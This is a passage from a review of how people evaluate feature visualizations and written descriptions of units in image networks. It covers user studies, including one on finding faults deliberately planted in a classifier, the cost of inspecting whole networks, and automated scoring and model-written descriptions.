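All of these displays help people understand how a unit responds to things that appear in a dataset. Synthetic images have one clear advantage in principle, because they can show something no available photograph contains. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people benefit from this.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to make 12 specific mistakes. For example, it labelled almost any picture with a small clownfish pasted on it as an albatross, and it often labelled photographs containing a fork as a cicada. Four mistakes depended on a pasted patch, four on the visual style of the whole image and four on an ordinary object. The researchers used nine methods to synthesize images for each wrong label. Participants saw ten of these images per mistake and had to pick the trigger from eight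 options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A different group of 100 people saw the images from each method, and another 100 saw the images from all nine together.

People's success rate did not exceed 50% with any single method. Pictures represented as spatial frequencies, as in the 2017 recipe, showed no convincing success. Feature visualizations of the class output did much better when a small network drew the picture from its pixel coordinates. Both approaches had the same aim, so how a program represents an image can determine whether people find the fault. Pictures of inner units linked to the wrong label helped less than pictures of the label's own output, probably because many showed things unrelated to the fault. No method revealed the style faults reliably.

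The nine methods did not include natural exemplars. The closest was SNAFUE, which uses synthetic patches to search for real image patches that fool the network in a similar way. It was one of the best methods, along with two that made synthetic patches with an image generator. This suggests that real images can help even with unfamiliar faults, as long as something guides the search for those images.

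Casper and colleagues also tested 16 heatmap methods, but without people. They gave each method images that contained a trigger patch and measured how well the heatmap matched the patch's position. Most methods did little better, if at all, than a simple edge detector, which is a poor result, especially as the patch was already in the image. But this test compares a heatmap with a known location, while the other compares people's answers with a known trigger, so the results don't show which kind of display people would use better.

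Planted faults are also probably easier to find than real ones, because the training creates a strong link between trigger and label. The researchers note this and add that failing their test isn't necessarily strong evidence against a method.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one team in this follow-up contest beat the earlier best score of 49% with a retrained image generator. The teams also had to name four secret triggers by any method they liked. The team with the image generator found all four, as did a team whose method ranked words instead of making pictures. Prototype Generation, which stays closest to classic feature visualization and deliberately makes weak assumptions about natural images, found three. Its designers explain that maximizing a class output tends to bring out the strong, ordinary features of the class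 and obscure the subtle fault. Style faults remained hard to find.

### Recent studies compare close relatives

More recent studies haven't filled the gap. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to name an object from a heatmap and the parts of the photograph it kept visible, but all four methods compared produced heatmaps. The user study in *DEXTER* had 100 crowd workers judge whether a generated image shared the colour, shape, texture or meaning of a highlighted region in a photograph, which took them 10.3 minutes on average. It compared DEXTER with DiffExplainer, which also generates images, and the photograph was again the standard for judging the methods rather than one of the methods compared.

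*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a more demanding task, in which sixteen people each spent about two hours judging whether features were interpretable, answering yes, maybe or no. The study compared sparse autoencoder features with neurons, so it is more relevant to choosing which units to interpret than to choosing how to visualize them.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies optimized images to a new setting, the inside of image generators, and argues that they reveal structure that dataset examples don't. If so, the two kinds of image would work best side by side. Finding out whether people understand more from the pair requires testing what they have learned. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), which draws on a survey about explanations of animal photographs, concludes that simple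 satisfaction questionnaires aren't enough for this.

### Why the scores don't form a ranking

The table gives the main human result for each method, with the computing time per picture where the studies report it.

| Method and study | Task | Human result | Time per picture | Missing measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACO, Fel and colleagues | Choose between two covered copies | Log-odds 0.69 to 0.92 above no pictures | 23 to 28 s | Photographs as references; inner units |
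| VITAL, Görgün and colleagues | Rate, match and name | About ten times as many high ratings; naming similarity over 0.2 higher | 40 s (class); 2 to 3 min (inner) | Photographs as a rival; reading time |
| VITAL, same team | Choose between two covered copies | 95% on inner units, against 89% for MACO | As above | A group without pictures |
| EnergyDPS, Zhou and colleagues | Describe and rate clarity | 2.88 out of 4, against 2.02 for MACO | 96 s | Ratings of photographs; whether the descriptions were right |
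| Heatmaps and feature attacks, Singla and colleagues | Describe, rate ease, pick the most useful view | 43% heatmaps, 18% attacks, 32% both | Not reported | Accuracy with each view alone |
| Nine synthesis methods, Casper and colleagues | Pick the trigger from eight options | 49% for the best | Not reported | Photographs and heatmaps judged by people |

VITAL's score of 95% and the best fault-finding method's 49% don't mean that VITAL is about twice as good, because the score expected from guessing depends on the number of options. The fault-finding task had eight options, so 49% is nearly four times the score for guessing. If it had only two, 49% would be about chance.

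Correcting for the number of options doesn't solve the problem, because some questions are easier than others to answer without the explanation. In the MACO pilot, people got 83% right without any pictures, and Colin and colleagues found that people beat chance even with uninformative references. Each score therefore needs its own baseline, measured without the explanation. Of the studies in the table, only the one by Fel and colleagues measured this baseline.

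The units also differ. A class such as broccoli has a familiar look and a name, but an inner unit may have neither. MACO's results vary accordingly. In one study, its pictures clearly helped people with classes. In another, they received few high ratings next to VITAL's. In a third, different people's ratings ranged from 1.02 to 2.77 out of 4. Ratings also depend on what else participants have just seen, so a picture can score lower when a more realistic one appears beside it.

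Newer visualizations tend to be easier to recognize than older ones. We don't yet know whether they save a reader any work over looking at nine photographs, because no one has compared them with natural example images on the same units and questions.

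## The time and money needed to inspect a whole network

Most experiments so far have tested fewer than a hundred units per network, because people's time is expensive. Someone who wants to know what every part of a network does would have to inspect thousands.

### The price of one unit

GoogLeNet has roughly 7,000 units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that running their forced-choice test on all of them would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. That is about $3.60 per unit, or about 12 cents for each of the 30 responses they collected per unit.

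Participants earned $2.79 for a session with 40 real questions, so 210,000 usable responses would require 5,250 sessions and about $14,600 in pay. Discarded sessions probably account for much of the remaining cost. In the study, 57,310 of 133,310 responses failed the quality checks, 10,570 of them only because the worker had already taken part. If researchers paid for failed sessions at the same rate, pay alone would come to about $25,700.

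In the experiment with covered photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues reported in 2021 that 24,439 trials took more than 81 participant hours, including pilots, or about 12 seconds per trial. The 2023 pay of $2.79 per session covers 11 minutes at the target wage of $15 an hour. A session had 55 questions, including practice and catch trials, which again works out to about 12 seconds per question.

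Only 40 of those 55 questions produced usable data, so each usable answer took nearly 17 seconds of work. At 30 answers per unit, inspecting one unit takes more than eight minutes and inspecting all of GoogLeNet takes about 980 hours, not counting discarded sessions.

The price also depends on how thoroughly researchers test each unit. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2024 that testing 70 million units from 835 networks with people would cost over a billion dollars. At $3.60 per unit, it would cost about $250 million. The billion-dollar figure is consistent with the 2023 study, which cost at least $12,000 for 767 units, or about $15.60 each. In that study, researchers tested many units several times, with different kinds of images and at different levels of difficulty.

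### Evaluating a method and using it

These prices are all for evaluating explanations, which doesn't require testing every unit. Before the 2023 experiment, the researchers calculated that 86 units per network would be enough to detect a ten-point difference, but they used 84 so the numbers would divide evenly. At $3.60 per unit, testing one network with one kind of reference image costs about $300. The 30 answers per unit are also for evaluation, because one person's choice between two photographs is weak evidence of how hard a unit is.

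An analyst who uses the images to understand a network needs far fewer readers per unit, perhaps one or two, but has to inspect every unit, not just a random sample, to cover the whole network. Each unit also takes longer, because the analyst has to decide what it responds to and write that down. The crowd workers who did this for Singla and colleagues took about two and a half minutes per feature, roughly twelve times as long as a forced-choice question takes.

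A simple formula gives the total reading time:

T = U × m × R / 60

Here T is the time in hours, U the number of units, m the minutes one reader spends on one unit, and R the number of people who read each unit. For GoogLeNet, with 7,000 units, 2.5 minutes per unit and two readers, T is about 583 hours. That is nearly 15 weeks of full-time work and costs $8,750 at $15 an hour.

The weakest assumption is the value of m. It comes from crowd workers who saw photographs, heatmaps and exaggerated photographs of a different network's features, and nobody in that study tested whether their descriptions were right. With one minute per unit the total would be 233 hours, and with ten minutes it would be 2,333. The formula also doesn't account for readers speeding up, tiring or taking breaks, or for any time they spend settling disagreements or checking their guesses on new images.

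Using synthetic images instead of photographs might add little to this total. Borowski and colleagues found that correct answers took about 3.7 seconds longer with synthetic images, which would add about 14 hours to the 583 over 14,000 readings. But they measured this on a much quicker task, and the difference may be greater when people have to put a feature into words.

An average also hides the units that take longest. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 16 participants spent about two hours each, or about 32 hours in total, just judging whether features were interpretable. They saw real images and the patches that activated each feature most, so the study didn't measure how long synthetic images take. The researchers also labelled 6,600 features themselves, 200 per layer, and cross-checked the labels. They found that features in the middle layers often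 took a lot of mental effort to interpret. Some responded to the narrow space between two objects, and others to vanishing points.

Even 6,600 labels cover only some of the features a sparse autoencoder produces. For example, if a layer describes each part of an image with 768 numbers and the autoencoder has ten features for each number, that layer alone has 7,680 features, more than all the units in GoogLeNet.

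### Choosing which images people label

One way to reduce the human work is to ask people about fewer images. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this when people check a text description of a unit.

Suppose the description is "lizard". Earlier studies usually showed raters the photographs that activated the unit most and asked whether the description fitted. That can't reveal whether other lizards leave the unit inactive, or whether something else activates it moderately. Oikarinen and colleagues instead measure the correlation, over a whole collection of N images, between the activation and the presence of a lizard:

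ρ = (1/N) · Σ āᵢ c̄ᵢ

For image i, āᵢ is the unit's activation and c̄ᵢ records whether the image contains a lizard. The bars mean that both are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A computer can calculate the activations cheaply, but people have to provide the lizard labels. Having three people label all 50,000 images would cost about $600 for this one description.

A small random sample is no use if lizards are rare. If one image in a thousand contains a lizard, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none, and the correlation is then impossible to calculate. Importance sampling picks the informative images more often and gives each of them less weight to compensate:

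ρ_S = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ/qᵢ) āᵢ c̄ᵢ

The sum now runs over the n sampled images. Image i has a chance pᵢ = 1/N of being drawn uniformly at random and a chance qᵢ of being drawn under the new scheme. An image that is 50 times as likely to be drawn as before counts for one fiftieth as much.

The best images to draw are those where the product of āᵢ and c̄ᵢ is far from zero, but nobody knows c̄ᵢ until people have labelled the image. The program therefore starts with a guess ĉᵢ from SigLIP, a network trained on images and text, and sets

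qᵢ ∝ |āᵢ ĉᵢ + 0.001|

where the small constant is meant to give every image some chance of selection. If SigLIP guesses badly, the estimate becomes noisier, but the weights largely stop SigLIP's opinion from pulling it in one direction. The scheme needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same accuracy, both in simulations and with real crowd workers. The test with crowd workers covered only five units, all with clear concepts such as lizards, so the saving may be smaller for vaguer ones.

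These crowd workers were also wrong about 13% of the time. Among a thousand images with one lizard, a rater would wrongly see lizards in about 130. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. If that prior is 1% and two raters both say yes, the probability of a lizard is 31%. With a prior of 50% from SigLIP, the same two answers make the probability 98%. Taking the prior from SigLIP reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

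This second saving lets SigLIP influence the result. One of the methods they compared, Linear Explanations, had used SigLIP to choose its descriptions. On a vision transformer, it came first with either prior, but switching from a neutral prior to SigLIP's raised its average correlation from 0.15 to 0.24 and nearly doubled its lead over the next method.

With 90 images and two raters per image, checking one description costs $0.72. Checking one description per unit in GoogLeNet would cost about $5,000, a fifth of the price of the forced-choice test. But a person or a program has to write the descriptions first.

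### A score that needs no participants

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants in the forced-choice task with a program. It uses DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look, which its developers had adjusted to match people's judgements. For a query image q and a set of references E, the program averages the similarity between q and each reference to get s(q, E). It then calculates how much more each query resembles the strongly activating references E⁺ than the weakly activating ones E⁻:

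Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

The correct query is q⁺ and the wrong one is q⁻. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)))

and the unit's score is the average of p over 20 questions. The researchers set α, the only adjustable number, using 5% of the units from the 2023 study. (They give it as 0.16, but multiplying by 0.16 couldn't produce a score above 0.66, and they report scores of 0.99. Presumably the program divides by 0.16, which makes α about 6.) If a zebra has a Δ⁺ of 0.20 and a bowl of soup has a Δ⁻ of −0.10, the program gives itself about an 87% chance of choosing the zebra.

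The program's scores closely match people's. With photographs as references, the correlation was 0.98 for whole-network averages and 0.80 for individual units. Each person-based score is noisy because it rests on only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimated that this noise alone would limit the correlation for individual units to 0.82. With synthetic images, the correlation was 0.95 for network averages.

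They also tested the program's predictions on new units. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 untested units the program rated easiest and the 42 it rated hardest, then recruited 236 people for the test. People did best on the units rated easiest, worst on those rated hardest, and in between on randomly chosen units. Scoring a whole network takes less than an hour on average on one graphics processor, compared with the 980 hours of human work estimated above.

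Earlier attempts were less successful. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) found that measures computed without people didn't represent what mattered to people. The 2024 score probably does better because it imitates one task. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also computes measures from example images, such as how clear their common theme is and whether they show several unrelated things. It then compares these measures with people's perception.

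The program predicts people's scores about as well as the noise allows, just by comparing pictures and without identifying what a unit responds to. This supports the suspicion that people can also do much of the forced-choice task by matching pictures. The program also uses the weakly activating references, so it can benefit from elimination as people can.

A high score is therefore not always a good sign. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50, its average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as the network got better at classifying. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for things like colours and later replaces them with more complex ones. They also warn that designing networks to score well could produce networks that are still hard to understand.

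The score is probably most useful to an analyst for planning. It can pick out units whose most strongly activating photographs have no obvious theme, so the analyst can set aside more time for them. But someone still has to say what each unit does, and a unit that is easy to interpret in this test may not be easy with photographs that activate it less strongly.

### Descriptions written by models

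Language models can write the description of a feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual process for sparse autoencoder features. A language model writes a description from examples that activate the feature, a second step scores the description by how well it predicts activations, and the scores are then combined for the whole set of features. In the first well-known version, from 2023, GPT-4 simulated the activations. A later system, Delphi, used an easier prediction task and open models, and was about 150 times cheaper.

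The process can run without anyone looking at an example. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model is given up to five of the image-and-text samples that most activate a feature and writes a short, one-sentence description of it. The model then classifies new samples by whether they fit the description. The paper uses the F1 score of these classifications, which penalizes both false matches and missed ones, as a "lightweight proxy" for confidence in the description.

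Oikarinen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how accurate such descriptions are for image networks, because they had people check the descriptions against the full range of activations. They tested five methods on 100 random units in each of two networks. The table shows the average correlations between descriptions and activations.

| Method | How it produces a description | Correlation |
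| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear Explanations | Picks the concept from a list that best fits all activations | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Picks a concept with the help of an image-and-text network | 0.16 |
| MAIA | A language model inspects, edits and generates images | 0.12 |
| INVERT | Picks a label from the dataset | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model describes the strongest images | 0.12 |

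A correlation of 0.19 means that the description accounts for about 4% of the variation in the unit's activation. This figure understates the description's accuracy, because raters made mistakes and a yes-or-no label can't track a response that varies by degrees. A description could also be right about the images that activate the unit most and still score badly. Even so, an analyst who used one of these descriptions to predict activations for ordinary photographs would often be wrong.

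The two methods that let a language model write descriptions freely did no better than methods that pick them from a list. Oikarinen and colleagues think one reason is that the free-writing methods use only highly activating images, which makes their descriptions too specific. These tests used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and current models may well write better descriptions. But highly activating images alone will still not show how the unit responds to other images.

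Writing the descriptions can also be expensive. Describing 100 units with MAIA cost $65 in one network and $116 in the other. At those prices, describing 7,000 units would cost between $4,550 and $8,120. The upper figure is close to the $8,750 estimated above for two human readers. Methods that pick descriptions from a list avoid these charges.

Some methods produce a logical formula, such as "(cat and white) or dog", for each of several ranges of a unit's activation. Using several ranges helps with moderate activations, but earlier versions needed people to outline every object in a large set of photographs. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, call that work costly and prone to inconsistencies, and use a segmentation model to draw the outlines instead. They compared the two approaches on 512 units by measuring the overlap between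 the areas where the unit was active and the areas the formula picked out (the shared area divided by the area either covers). In the strongest range of activations, the overlap was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with people's. In the weakest range, it was 0.212 with the model's outlines and 0.219 with people's.

Replacing the human outlines therefore seems to lose little, but an overlap of 0.08 is low for both. The user also has to supply the list of concepts, and a formula can include only concepts on that list. Some features may not suit words at all. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that some patterns were hard to describe concisely although the images showed them clearly, so a reader still needs the images for those features.

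### Whether checking is cheaper than reading

Automation can probably remove most of the human work from comparing methods. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the crowd workers with SigLIP, they got nearly the same ranking of the five methods. The forced-choice score also produces a ranking of networks similar to people's. A researcher who wants to know which of two methods is better on average could use such a score for most of the work and test with people at the end.

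Someone still has to check that the automatic test measures the right thing. Chen trained a small model to predict a language model's activations from stored passages without any description, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with descriptions, so the passages themselves contained clues to the activations. On passages cut at random positions, which removed those clues, a different scoring model achieved an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. The descriptions did contain information, but the original passages were a poor way to measure it. Finding such a flaw takes expert time, but only once per test, so the time per unit is small when the same test covers thousands of units.

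Researchers often do little to check the individual descriptions. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that human evaluation is less common in this field than in related areas of language research. When people do take part, they most often judge whether a description fits the strongest examples, a check that Oikarinen and colleagues criticize.

Suppose an analyst checks every description and starts again whenever one is wrong. If a check takes v minutes, reading a unit from scratch takes m minutes, and a share e of the descriptions are wrong, the average time per unit is v + e·m. Automation saves time only if

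v < (1 − e) · m

If m is 2.5 minutes, v is 1 minute and 40% of descriptions are wrong (e = 0.4), the average time is 2 minutes, a fifth less than m. If 60% are wrong, there is no saving. These values of v and e are guesses, and the formula optimistically assumes that the analyst notices every mistake. A wrong description can still fit all the photographs with the strongest activations, so catching it would require checking other photographs, which would increase v.

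An analyst who needs only a rough overview of the network can check a random sample of 400 descriptions, which is enough to estimate the share of wrong ones to within about 5 percentage points. At a minute each, this takes under seven hours instead of 583. The analyst can then search all the descriptions for units to examine more closely.

The sample won't show which of the remaining descriptions are wrong. Before switching off a unit described as "watermark", an analyst would have to study that unit's images and test it on new ones. Automation probably reduces the total work a great deal here, because the analyst studies a handful of units instead of thousands, but it may save very little work on each of those units.
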